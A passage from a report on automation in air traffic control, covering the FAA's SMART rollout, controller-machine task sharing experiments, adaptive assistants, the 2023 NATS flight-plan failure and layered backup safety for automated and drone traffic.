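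Most of the systems in the previous section do not meet these rules. Under Erzberger's Advanced Airspace Concept, the controller lacks complete control because the software must approve even the controller's own changes. The controller also lacks complete control at level 4 of Europe's *ATM Master Plan*, and at level 3 for any traffic they have handed over. Mallard would probably meet the rules if it only suggested instructions, as its designers propose for now.

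IFATCA represents people whose jobs are at stake, and its 2025 paper lists possible job losses among automation's effects. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, although the 1998 panel, which was not a controllers' body, proposed much the same limit. The federation is less opposed to change than its rules suggest. In its 2024 review, it accepts that the air traffic system can't cope with growing traffic without new tools and more automation. The principle that responsibility should fall as automation rises would hardly be necessary if software only ever advised, so IFATCA seems to be preparing for the possibility that it will lose the argument for keeping software advisory.

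### SMART in practice

On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence, a software company, for two linked systems. The first, Flow Management Data and Services, compares expected traffic with available capacity. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes it as the new technological backbone of the FAA's Command Center, which manages traffic flow across the country. The second, SMART, is an addition to the first that coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart, sometimes weeks or months ahead.

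The FAA began using SMART in a limited mode on 21 September, in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. Staff previously had to piece together much of this kind of information from separate screens and spreadsheets.

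Suppose SMART predicts that storms will crowd too many evening departures onto one route out of Washington. As Ryan explains, the recommendation passes through several hands:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward a scheduling recommendation to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The Command Center sends it on to the air traffic facilities concerned.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to follow it.
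4. Controllers separate whatever traffic results.

This is close to what the 1998 panel wanted. SMART automates much of the information handling and suggests an action, and people decide whether to carry it out. This process is slow compared with tactical control, but that matters much less when the flights are still at the gate.

By 10 November, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, according to FAA figures that Ryan reports. On average, each arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, for a total saving of about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons. But the trial was small, with fewer than four such flights a day across three busy airports. The savings also depend on an estimate of how each flight would have gone without the change, and they measure efficiency, not whether controllers had fewer conflicts to solve.

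The reroutes may also conflict with the panel's advice to keep routes fairly constant rather than change them flight by flight, because controllers build their picture of a sector partly on familiar routes. This is a minor problem if SMART moves flights between established routes, but if it creates a new path for each flight, planning could make the controllers' work harder even as it shortens the journey.

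### The dispute over testing

The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, after weeks of questions from members of Congress about its testing. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called on the FAA that day to suspend it. He said the agency hadn't consulted or trained controllers, while the FAA said staff reviewed every recommendation (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). A conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

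On 9 October Beyer and more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until it had answered their questions about safety testing, training and oversight. Beyer wanted the agency to demonstrate the tool's safety through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing, and to publish the findings. Four days later, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to audit how the FAA had managed SMART's safety risks, how it measured the tool's performance and how it planned the rollout. Wilkinson reports that they feared SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

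The speed of the expansion strengthened their complaint. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation but took SMART nationwide after 50 days. Less than a week before the launch, Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI, as Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026). The FAA didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion. Beyer's demands largely matched the 1998 panel's advice to introduce tools gradually, involve their users and monitor early results closely.

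Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to halt departures nationwide for more than four hours. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials blamed ageing equipment and ruled out SMART, saying that it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a plausible reason to think SMART didn't cause the failure, but it has no bearing on whether SMART's recommendations are good.

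Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had yet to receive "any substantive information" proving that the FAA had validated the system before taking it nationwide, as Ryan reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). They asked what data the agency had used for validation and how control would continue if SMART failed, and raised reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. They set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

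SMART could do only limited harm because a bad recommendation has to get past several people, and controllers still separate the aircraft afterwards. But a bad recommendation could send too much traffic to one sector, and the managers who review recommendations are also susceptible to automation bias. Independent testing could measure how often the predicted congestion occurs and whether a reroute overloads somewhere else. If the lawmakers get that evidence, they will learn more about SMART from it than they did from the ground stop.

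### Is better planning enough?

The main objection to keeping controllers in charge of separation is that it also keeps today's capacity limit. If a controller can safely monitor about 15 aircraft, even a perfect schedule won't let that person monitor 30. Supporters reply that better planning reduces conflicts for the same number of flights. Bedford argued similarly that SMART would reduce congestion and ease controllers' workload.

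Simple arithmetic supports this, up to a point. Suppose a sector has 20 aircraft at one time and 10 half an hour later. That makes 190 possible pairs, then 45, for a total of 235. With 15 aircraft each time, the total is 210. Spreading the same traffic evenly removes about a tenth of the pairs and keeps the busier period within the 15-aircraft limit. Once traffic is even, though, smoothing can't reduce the number of pairs or the peak any further. If demand doubles, even a perfectly smooth schedule puts 30 aircraft in each period.

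Planners can also move flights to emptier airspace, which the FAA says the present system leaves unused in large amounts. But they can't settle separation hours in advance. An aircraft cruising at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so a flight running one minute late is already further from its planned position than the 5-mile minimum. Planning can make conflicts less common, but a controller still has to solve the ones that remain. (The "scheduling conflicts" that Bedford wants SMART to reduce are mostly clashes between timetables and capacity, so removing them doesn't necessarily remove predicted losses of separation.)

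How much this matters depends on how much traffic grows. Smoother schedules and unused airspace might absorb most of the increase if traffic grows by a quarter, but almost certainly not if it doubles.

Supporters have a better answer to the other half of the objection, human error. Software can catch a wrong readback or warn of a missed conflict while leaving the decision to the controller. These aids won't catch everything, and partial automation with extra traffic did worst in NASA's 2012 simulation, which is a reason not to rely on them to increase capacity. IFATCA's workload rule would have ruled out that arrangement in real service, since nobody had shown it to be safe. A provider that followed the rule would limit traffic to what its controllers could handle, which would be safer but would delay passengers.

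## The case for dividing the traffic between controller and machine

In a middle view, the machine takes some of the flights or tasks and the controller keeps the rest. Supporters accept that software could make some decisions without approval, but they want controllers to keep handling live traffic to limit the out-of-the-loop problem. Researchers have proposed splitting the work by flight, by task, or by how well the controller is coping. Splitting by flight has the most experimental evidence.

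### Dividing by flight

*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, Gijs de Rooij's 2025 dissertation at Delft University of Technology, tested the idea with controllers from EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre. The centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany.

Under most automation plans, software takes over one function at a time for every flight. It might, for example, propose a solution to each conflict and leave the controller to check it. But a proper check can take as long as solving the conflict. If the software handles certain flights completely, the controller can work alongside it without having to review everything. De Rooij compares this to self-driving taxis, which operate without a driver but only in certain districts. The poor results of partial automation in NASA's 2012 simulation are consistent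 with this argument.

In the first experiment, six controllers each worked the same 90 minutes of simulated traffic, with 15 to 30 aircraft at a time. Their own flights appeared in green and the software's in blue, and they could hand over or take back any flight at any moment. The software kept blue flights apart by changing their levels, but it couldn't turn them or give them shortcuts. If a blue flight conflicted with a green one (a mixed conflict), the controller had to solve it.

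The controllers delegated most of the traffic to the software, keeping flights for only 23 per cent of the total flight time. Yet they issued 51 per cent of the instructions, often by taking a flight, giving it a shortcut and handing it back. Their workload ratings were not clearly related to the share of flights they delegated. Most ignored the display's suggestions about which flights to delegate, and three of the six rejected the idea of giving the software a whole sector. The controllers were happiest to delegate level flights with no conflicts ahead, and preferred to keep those with large climbs or descents.

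All six said they paid less attention to blue flights, even though they were still responsible for them. One controller was surprised by an alert, having missed a mixed conflict because the other aircraft was in "a sea of blue aircraft". In a later experiment, ten controllers looked for conflicts in still images of traffic, to which de Rooij then added one or two unfamiliar blue aircraft. The time they needed depended mostly on how many aircraft were new to them, less on the total number. A controller who has ignored fifteen blue flights and suddenly has to take them over would therefore start at a considerable disadvantage.

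The last experiment compared two ways of choosing the blue flights. Fourteen controllers licensed for the Brussels sectors worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice. Roughly half the flights were blue each time, and the controllers couldn't take any of those back.

In the flow-based split, the software received flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet, plus all Amsterdam arrivals and departures. For the interaction-based split, de Rooij simulated the flights' expected paths in advance and assigned flights to the same side, human or machine, if they were likely to come within 10 nautical miles of each other, looking 8 minutes ahead.

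| Result | Flow-based split | Interaction-based split |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alerts | 8, each with a different controller | None |
| Level changes issued per controller in the first 20 minutes | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who preferred this split (3 had no preference) | 2 | 9 |
| Controllers who disliked it "a great deal" | 5 | None |

With the interaction-based split, controllers also spent less effort checking green flights against blue ones. Total distance flown hardly differed. Workload was significantly lower only in the last five minutes, when the flow-based split happened to leave controllers with 63 per cent of the flights instead of 46, so that comparison wasn't fair.

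The large difference in alerts came mainly from one stream of traffic. Under a local agreement, Amsterdam arrivals should reach 25,000 feet ten miles before a point near the Dutch border. The software did not include this rule and brought them down later, into the path of a westbound green flight. The interaction-based split gave most of those arrivals to the controllers, who knew the rule. Better software might have prevented most of the alerts under either split.

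### When the machine's flight should move

A variation on the earlier example shows why mixed conflicts are awkward. Suppose the software is handling AEU666, now an Amsterdam arrival at 36,000 feet, and the controller is handling BAW123, which is cruising west at 32,000 feet. Both fly at 480 knots, and their paths cross at right angles in six minutes. The software plans to start AEU666's descent in four minutes, at 2,000 feet a minute, which would bring it to 32,000 feet at the crossing.

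AEU666 should move, because it has to descend anyway. If it started descending now, it would pass through BAW123's level in two minutes, with the aircraft still about 45 nautical miles apart, and BAW123 could carry on undisturbed.

In de Rooij's last experiment, the software could flag the conflict but left the controller to resolve it. The controller had no control over the blue flight and therefore had to move the green one. Participants disliked this and wanted a way to "nudge" the software into an earlier descent. One complained that "my green flights were often ignored by the computer".

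The rule was at least clear. If instead either side may solve a mixed conflict and neither knows what the other intends, both may wait and let the aircraft collide. Both may also act with three minutes left, the software by starting the descent a minute early and the controller by sending BAW123 down to 30,000 feet.

| Who acts | AEU666 at the crossing | BAW123 at the crossing | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
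| Nobody | 32,000 feet | 32,000 feet | None |
| Only the software | 30,000 feet | 32,000 feet | 2,000 feet |
| Only the controller | 32,000 feet | 30,000 feet | 2,000 feet |
| Both | 30,000 feet | 30,000 feet | None |

Either move alone would have solved the conflict, but together they recreate it at a lower level. If each side then reacts to the other's correction, the same thing can happen again with less time left.

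De Rooij recommends that the software solve a mixed conflict when its own flight still has to climb or descend and the controller's flight is already at its exit level. Under that rule, the software would solve this conflict. For less obvious cases, controllers should be able to ask the software to act, and one participant suggested colour-coding each conflict to show who must solve it. A clear label prevents the controller and the software from acting at once, but the controller still has to check that AEU666 starts descending in time.

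### ARGOS at Maastricht

The Maastricht centre is developing ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System) along these lines. ARGOS would take "basic" flights, such as overflights that need little attention. Controllers would keep complex ones, such as flights that change level several times and may affect many others. The centre could use the time saved to run larger or busier sectors with the same staff.

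As de Rooij describes it, ARGOS would have three operating levels, numbered differently from those in the European roadmap:

1. ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight, and the controller approves it, rejects it or asks for another. ARGOS sends approved instructions to aircraft with data link.
2. An algorithm assigns some flights to ARGOS, which plans and carries out their control. The controller handles the rest and can take back any flight.
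3. ARGOS handles every flight and alerts the controller when one falls outside what it can manage. The controller monitors that flight or takes it back, which returns the system to level 2.

Only level 2 divides the traffic between controller and machine. Level 1 is management by consent, and level 3 is management by exception for the whole sector. So if ARGOS works well, shared control may be a step towards supervision.

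Level 2 depends on choosing the right flights, and there may not be enough easy ones. In the Brussels traffic, only 14 per cent of flights had no planned change of altitude. Allowing changes of up to 5,000 feet raised the share to 36 per cent. De Rooij reached about half only by adding the Amsterdam arrivals and departures, which caused trouble.

Measuring complexity directly is also difficult. Fifteen controllers rated individual flights in snapshots of real traffic and broadly agreed about the easiest and hardest. A statistical model identified 89 per cent of the nearby aircraft that every controller for the sector had picked as relevant, but it explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in their complexity ratings. De Rooij suggests sending doubtful flights to the controller, since wrongly delegating a complex flight does more harm than handling an easy one by hand. This is sensible,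 though it leaves the controller with more flights to handle.

Controllers at Maastricht already use some of the supporting tools. Since 2020, their menus have marked occupied flight levels in colour, and a display introduced in 2024 shows which combinations of heading and level are free of conflicts for the next 8 minutes. These tools help with any flight but leave the decision to the controller. EUROCONTROL's factsheet still presents the full ARGOS system as a plan, so it was probably not yet controlling live flights on its own in late 2026.

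### Dividing by task

Software could instead do certain jobs for every flight while the controller does the others. The German Aerospace Center has proposed a digital co-controller, which would replace one member of the two-person sector team. If it replaced the planning controller, the executive controller would still separate aircraft, and there would be time to correct most of the software's errors. But the software would also have to detect the executive controller's mistakes, as the human planner does now, or the sector would lose a safeguard.

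*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for Sweden, where traffic is growing and a staff shortage is expected. The assistant would carry out some tasks by itself while coordinating with the controller and keeping them informed.

Controllers seem fairly open to sharing work with the machine if they can keep the urgent decisions. When de Rooij asked the six participants in the first experiment how they would divide tasks, they suggested sharing or handing over routine and longer-term work but preferred to keep short-term decisions. They said the first task to hand over could be transferring flights to the next sector, provided they could reject a transfer or start one early.

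The tasks still depend on one another. De Rooij cites research in which automating conflict detection, while controllers continued to solve the conflicts, reduced their awareness and made their solutions less efficient. Dividing the traffic by flight keeps detection and solution together, at least when both aircraft in a conflict are assigned to the controller or both to the machine.

### Dividing by the controller's state

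The amount of help could also change from minute to minute. CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a European research project from 2023 to 2026, combined traffic data with measurements of the controller's brain activity and other signals of workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the assistant might respond to a predicted problem by increasing automation, turning on extra tools or requesting a sector split.

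Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, set out the rules for such changes. The paper comes from ENAC, the French civil aviation university, and NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. CODA has three modes:

- In Manual mode, it monitors and informs.
- In Proactive-Light mode, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
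- In Proactive-Strong mode, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

The traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's state can each trigger a change of mode. CODA rates each one from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and for the near future, and takes a weighted average of the two ratings. The highest of the three averages determines the mode. Suppose traffic is medium now and will soon be high. With equal weights, it scores 2.5. If tasks score 1.5 and the controller's state scores 2, the overall score is 2.5. With thresholds of, say, 2.2 for Proactive-Light and 2.7 for Proactive-Strong, CODA would start offering help but wouldn't take over tasks unasked.

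Because the formula uses the highest score, one trigger could be enough to take work away from the controller. Read literally, this could happen to a controller who is drowsy on a quiet night and might be better off with more to do. Veyrié and colleagues seem to intend the controller's state to count mainly when traffic or tasks are also demanding. They also bar CODA from entering Proactive-Strong mode if its estimate of the controller's state is unreliable.

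The screen places flight cards in two columns, one for the controller and one for CODA, to show who owns each task. A card moves across when ownership changes. An earlier version had a third column for unassigned tasks, but controllers questioned it and suggested showing pending tasks between the other two. A timeline shows what is coming up, and short messages explain why CODA plans to act.

In this design, CODA may handle only routine support tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code or preparing a handover. The limits depend on an instruction's purpose as well as its type. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow, but a speed change to keep two aircraft apart remains the controller's job. CODA may not handle flights in a suspected conflict. This design is much more cautious than ARGOS, and IFATCA would probably find it easier to accept.

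The project's final simulation went further and divided whole flights between controllers and an AI. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that four controllers took part in Madrid, and yellow circles marked the AI's flights. In one setting, controllers approved each transfer. In the other, the system assigned flights automatically, and controllers could take them back. Conflicts fell during peak traffic, vigilance and awareness improved, and stress and fatigue decreased. But mental workload didn't change significantly, partly because controllers had to monitor the AI's flights, and the amount of traffic handled didn't measurably increase. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, and the results can't show whether the more limited design would work.

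One worry is that the assistant will suddenly change mode and intervene while a controller is deliberately delaying an instruction, for instance to wait for a pilot's reply. Veyrié and colleagues try to prevent erratic switching by requiring a score to stay above a threshold for some time before CODA increases its assistance, and to fall below a lower threshold before CODA reduces it.

Controllers who reviewed the design wanted more warning. They called the five-second veto period "much too short" and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to see changes five or six minutes ahead and to be able to take a task back until CODA had started it. The designers adopted these points as requirements, including a longer or adjustable veto period. The requests seem reasonable, but they came from workshops with eight experienced controllers, only two of whom attended the final review. Veyrié and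 colleagues didn't measure whether the changes reduce surprise. A longer veto period also delays CODA's help, which matters most when the controller is overloaded.

### How much work does sharing save?

Mixed control can add more coordination than it removes. Suppose a sector has 30 aircraft, and the controller and the software take 15 each. Of the 435 pairs of aircraft that could conflict, 105 are entirely the controller's, 105 are entirely the software's, and 225 are mixed. If the controller must solve every mixed conflict, handing over half the aircraft still leaves them responsible for 330 pairs, or 76 per cent of the total.

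Most of those pairs will never come close, so the real burden depends on the routes. Still, the arithmetic helps explain why delegating flights may not reduce workload much. It also supports the designers' two main replies, which are to keep interacting flights on the same side and to let the software solve more of the mixed conflicts. If the software solved all the mixed conflicts, the controller would be left with 105 pairs, as in a sector with 15 aircraft.

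The first reply works only while flights follow their expected paths. De Rooij's experiments had no wind, storms or radio calls, and the software never failed. A line of storms could push blue flights into the paths of green ones they weren't expected to meet. The system could then reassign some flights, but at a busy moment the controller would receive aircraft they hadn't been following.

It is also unclear how well shared control keeps people engaged. In the last experiment, eye tracking suggested that controllers looked less at blue flights than at green ones, and that this difference was clearer with the interaction-based split. This is partly what the designers want, because a controller who watches every blue flight saves little effort. Handling the harder flights should keep the controller in practice, which is the best reason to prefer shared control to pure supervision. But runs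 of 25 or 90 minutes can't show whether skills last for years, and practice on the green flights doesn't keep the controller up to date on the blue ones.

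## The case for safety that does not depend on human takeover

Supervision by exception and shared control both hand traffic back to a person when the software can't handle it. A fourth view rejects that fallback. Providers want automation to let a sector hold more aircraft than a person can handle by hand, which means a person can't be the backup. Supporters of this view would keep a supervisor to set goals, manage the flow and deal with emergencies, but they want other systems and limits on traffic to keep the aircraft apart after a failure.

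### What the supervisor would inherit

A sector might hold 15 aircraft under manual control and 40 with automation. If the software stops when the sector is full, the supervisor has 25 aircraft too many and 780 possible pairs of aircraft to watch instead of 105. Some aircraft may be off their routes or level at an intermediate height, waiting for instructions that the software would have sent. At 15 seconds per aircraft, attending to each of the 40 takes ten minutes.

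Traffic has to thin out before one person can manage it. If a sector holds 40 aircraft and each takes 20 minutes to cross, two enter and two leave every minute. How quickly the number of aircraft falls depends on the neighbouring sectors.

| What the neighbours do | Aircraft after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | Time until 15 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all entries at once | 30 | 20 | 12.5 minutes |
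| Stop all entries after 5 minutes | 40 | 30 | 17.5 minutes |
| Cut entries at once to the rate a manual sector can take | 34 | 28 | 20 minutes |
| Halve entries at once | 35 | 30 | Never: the number settles at 20 |

In the best case, the sector is still over its manual limit for 12.5 minutes, plus the time the supervisor needs to notice the failure. This case also requires the neighbours to hold 25 extra aircraft in their own airspace. If the same failure has hit them, they have no room, and the number of aircraft falls only as they land or fly out of the affected region. If crossing that region takes an hour, it would take about 38 minutes for the number of aircraft to fall to 15, even with no new traffic.

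There may be some time before the next conflict, though. Erzberger's program solves each conflict when it is 8 minutes away, so if all its solutions work, the aircraft stay apart for about 8 minutes with no further instructions. With entries stopped, 24 aircraft would remain by then, which is still nine too many, and new conflicts would start to occur.

### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority set up, gives figures for a gap of this kind in Britain, although in processing flight plans rather than separating aircraft.

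The trouble began with a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. To extract the British part of the route, NATS's software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected the two nearest candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan, then accepted a point coded DVL. Two places shared that code. The aircraft would pass Deauville in France on its way out of British airspace, but the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the aircraft's exit from the UK long before its entry.

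The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that nothing false would reach controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both had shut down within about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand at seven terminals, at a total rate of about 60 an hour. The automated system typically handled 800 an hour in a busy period, with peaks of about 900. NATS and EUROCONTROL, which manages traffic flow across Europe, limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. They began to ease the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last of them by 18:03. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

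NATS estimated that matching 80 per cent of the automated capacity by hand would require about 200 more rostered staff during the busiest seven months of the year. It also expected that much typing to introduce more errors. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a full manual backup.

Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. That supports protecting people by limiting traffic, but the circumstances were favourable. Controllers could still see and direct the aircraft, and their system held four hours of processed flight data. NATS estimated that it could manage for about two hours before changes to those flights came in faster than staff could type them. An automated sector with 8 minutes of conflict-free flight has far less time. The CAA panel also pointed out that limits on departures can't hold back aircraft already in the air.

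### Backup layers and traffic limits

The Advanced Airspace Concept has several layers of protection, and none of them consists of a controller taking over the sector. Thipphavong, in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, a NASA study, sets them out in order:

1. The main program should solve nearly all conflicts.
2. TSAFE, the simpler backup on the ground, takes the last three minutes. A synthesised voice reads its instruction out in the cockpit.
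3. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners already carry, questions nearby aircraft electronically about their altitude and works out their distance. When a collision may be less than about 45 seconds away, it tells the pilots to climb or descend.
4. The pilots look out of the window and steer clear.

TSAFE exists because a conflict at short notice probably means that something has already gone wrong. Erzberger and Heere (2008) argued in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* that an independent system should handle these cases. Some follow from a failure in the main program, and others arise when an aircraft leaves its planned path. The main program predicts each aircraft's position from its flight plan, whereas TSAFE projects the aircraft's current motion. If BAW123 climbed through its assigned 33,000 feet by mistake, a forecast based on the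 approved path would still show it level, but TSAFE's would show it climbing towards AEU666.

Short-notice conflicts remained the weak point in NASA's simulations, and TSAFE is also less developed than the concept suggests. *TSAFE Interface Control Document V 2.0*, by Paielli and Bach, describes it as a research prototype for alerting controllers, a more modest task than sending instructions on its own.

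The other half of the case is limiting traffic in advance. Let *g* be the number of minutes the aircraft would stay apart if the main software sent nothing more. If aircraft take 20 minutes to cross the sector and all entries stop immediately, a fraction *g*/20 of them will have left after *g* minutes. For no more than 15 to remain, the sector can start with at most 15 ÷ (1 − *g*/20) aircraft.

The limit is 25 aircraft with 8 minutes of conflict-free flight and 37 with 12 minutes, close to the 40 that the automation could handle. If the neighbours need two minutes to stop sending traffic, the limits fall to 21 and 30. A provider could therefore raise capacity by making the software's plans last longer without attention. Mallard, the British planner, already checks its plans against 15 minutes of lost radio contact. But longer forecasts are less reliable, so a provider that relied on 12 minutes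 would want a working TSAFE to cover the errors.

Such a limit would give up some of the extra capacity, but the provider wouldn't need one person to grasp 40 unfamiliar aircraft at once. The supervisor would still have to manage the remaining 15, which is a task a person can handle.

### Drone traffic without a controller

Small drones are a working example of separation without controllers. In drone traffic management, operators use software services called suppliers, which share over the internet the volumes of airspace their operators plan to use. ASTM, an international standards body, published the common rules in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548.

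An operational intent, in this standard, is one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time, that should contain the whole flight. The operator's supplier makes the blocks large enough to allow for wind, navigation error and a late departure. Two intents conflict if any of their blocks overlap in both space and time. (This is a stricter test than a predicted loss of separation, since the drones themselves might never come close.)

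Suppose a delivery drone has reserved a corridor from 10:00 to 10:04, and another operator wants to cross it at 10:02. The second operator's supplier looks up nearby intents through a shared directory and finds the overlap. Higher-priority flights go first. If the two flights have equal priority and the regulator forbids overlaps, the one planned first keeps its place, so the second drone must cross higher, cross later or stay on the ground.

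Each intent is always in one of five states.

| State | What puts a flight there | Who is told | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the plan against current airspace information and found no forbidden overlap | Suppliers with flights nearby can obtain the plan | Activated, Contingent or Ended; Nonconforming if the start goes wrong |
| Activated | The operator's staff or software announces the start, or the drone moves | The flight's own supplier; nearby suppliers can still obtain the plan | Nonconforming, Contingent or Ended |
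| Nonconforming | The drone leaves its blocks, sends no position for too long, or tries to start early, late or in the wrong place | Suppliers whose flights overlap or are close to the affected airspace; they can request the drone's position | Activated, once the drone is back inside an agreed plan; otherwise Contingent or Ended |
| Contingent | Staff or software reports that the drone can't follow its plan, the supplier detects a loss of control, or the drone stays Nonconforming too long | The same suppliers, with the same right to request its position | Only Ended |
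| Ended | The operator or supplier closes the flight | Nobody receives further details; the supplier deletes the plan | Nothing |

If a gust pushes the delivery drone out of its corridor at 10:01, its supplier marks it Nonconforming and adds a block covering where it may go. The second operator's supplier receives a notice and passes it to the operator's staff or software, which might delay the crossing. If the first drone returns to its corridor, the extra block disappears and the flight is Activated again. If it has lost control, the supplier marks it Contingent and replaces the whole plan with the area it might reach.

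The notice works as an exception flag, but it goes to those who might be in the way, and software can act on it. It also comes with a block of airspace that every new flight has to avoid. Operators with flights already in the block are responsible for getting them out of the way. The qualifications that the operators' staff should hold are a matter for licensing.

ASTM estimates that planning of this kind makes mid-air collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often flights go wrong. If 90 per cent of drones take part and drones meet at random, both drones are in the system in only 81 per cent of encounters. The other 19 per cent are unprotected, so collisions can't fall by more than a factor of about five. A hundredfold reduction requires at least 99.5 per cent participation.

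F3548 also leaves out tactical conflicts, and it covers crewed aircraft only where someone has reserved airspace for them, so drones need other means of avoiding anything the plans miss. Wing, a drone delivery company, and Robinson Helicopter disagree about how far to rely on strategic deconfliction (removing conflicts in advance) versus dynamic deconfliction (adjusting to conflicts as they arise), according to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*. In the United States, the FAA's rule for flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

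NASA's Digital Flight concept would extend automated self-separation to other highly automated aircraft. These aircraft would share airspace with conventional traffic under a new operating mode, because the existing flight rules rely on people to manage conflicts. The evidence from drones applies only partly to airliners. Many drones carry no passengers and can hover or land in a field when a plan fails, whereas an airliner has to keep moving at several miles a minute.

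### Can the layers fail together?

Backup layers are most valuable when they fail independently. Suppose three layers each fail in one dangerous encounter in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one encounter in a billion. If the layers also share a component that fails in one encounter in 100,000 and disables them all, the combined failure rate rises ten thousandfold, to about one in 100,000.

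Thipphavong's model simulates encounters that would become near-collisions if nothing intervened, with each component failing at an estimated rate. About 2.9 in 100 million encounters still ended as near-collisions. In 2.7 of those 2.9, the ground system couldn't locate at least one of the aircraft, so neither the main program nor TSAFE could help. Cases in which both programs detected the conflict but couldn't find or deliver a solution were almost a million times rarer.

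The safety case depends heavily on the transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude. The ground system uses it to locate the aircraft, TSAFE sends its instructions through it, and TCAS can't work without it. When Thipphavong assumed transponder failures were 100 times more likely, the average time between near-collisions fell from 87 years to 3. The last layer also depends on a person, the pilot, who has to see and avoid the other aircraft. When pilots were assumed to fail at this half the time instead of 30 per cent of the time, the average fell from 87 years to 46.

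These figures are better for comparing weak points than for predicting accidents. The model assumes that any solution that reaches the cockpit works, and that monitors catch component faults that occur more than eight minutes before a near-collision. It also leaves out primary radar, which can find an aircraft with a dead transponder by detecting echoes from its body. Feeding those echoes to the backup would be a fairly direct way to remove its largest shared weakness.

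The British failure involved a software fault shared by the main and backup systems. NATS had given the two systems separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but both ran the same program on the same type of hardware. This protects well against a burnt-out circuit but offers no protection against a flight plan that the program can't process. Supporters of layered protection reply that designers should vary the software too. NATS already does this for its radar and its radio links with aircraft, but for flight plans it cited the cost of developing and checking a second program. Different software also isn't enough by itself, because two teams can make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification.

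NATS's specification correctly required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer left out the necessary logic when writing the code, and testing before delivery didn't catch the omission. The system then processed more than 15 million flight plans without this combination of circumstances arising. By a standard statistical rule, a failure-free run of that length supports a failure rate below about one in five million, and only if future plans resemble past ones. Confirming Thipphavong's estimate in the same way would take about 100 million dangerous encounters without a single near-collision.

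Nobody can wait for that, so testers have to look for shared faults deliberately. Drone traffic management has begun to do this. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers that detect conflicts and monitor flights to submit a report from an accepted set of tests. The automated tests that InterUSS publishes for F3548 try to create a flight directly in the Nonconforming or Contingent state and check that the system refuses. Otherwise, a supplier could reserve airspace without coordinating with anyone. Similar tests for automated separation would feed the same bad data to the main program and its backup, and cut off the position reports that both use.

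## Can a supervisor notice a failure and take over in time?

The four views disagree about whether a supervisor can take over in time, whether exception flags will direct attention to the right cases, whether intent displays are accurate, and what skills the job needs and a licence should certify. Supervision by exception and shared control depend most on the supervisor being able to take over. If supervisors can take over quickly, a provider can run more traffic with less independent protection.

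In 1997 the National Research Council gave people the backup role partly because software was poor at detecting its own failures. A supervisor may therefore have to notice a failure without help before responding to it. Researchers have studied how failures are noticed much more than how people recover from them.

### Watching traffic that someone else controls

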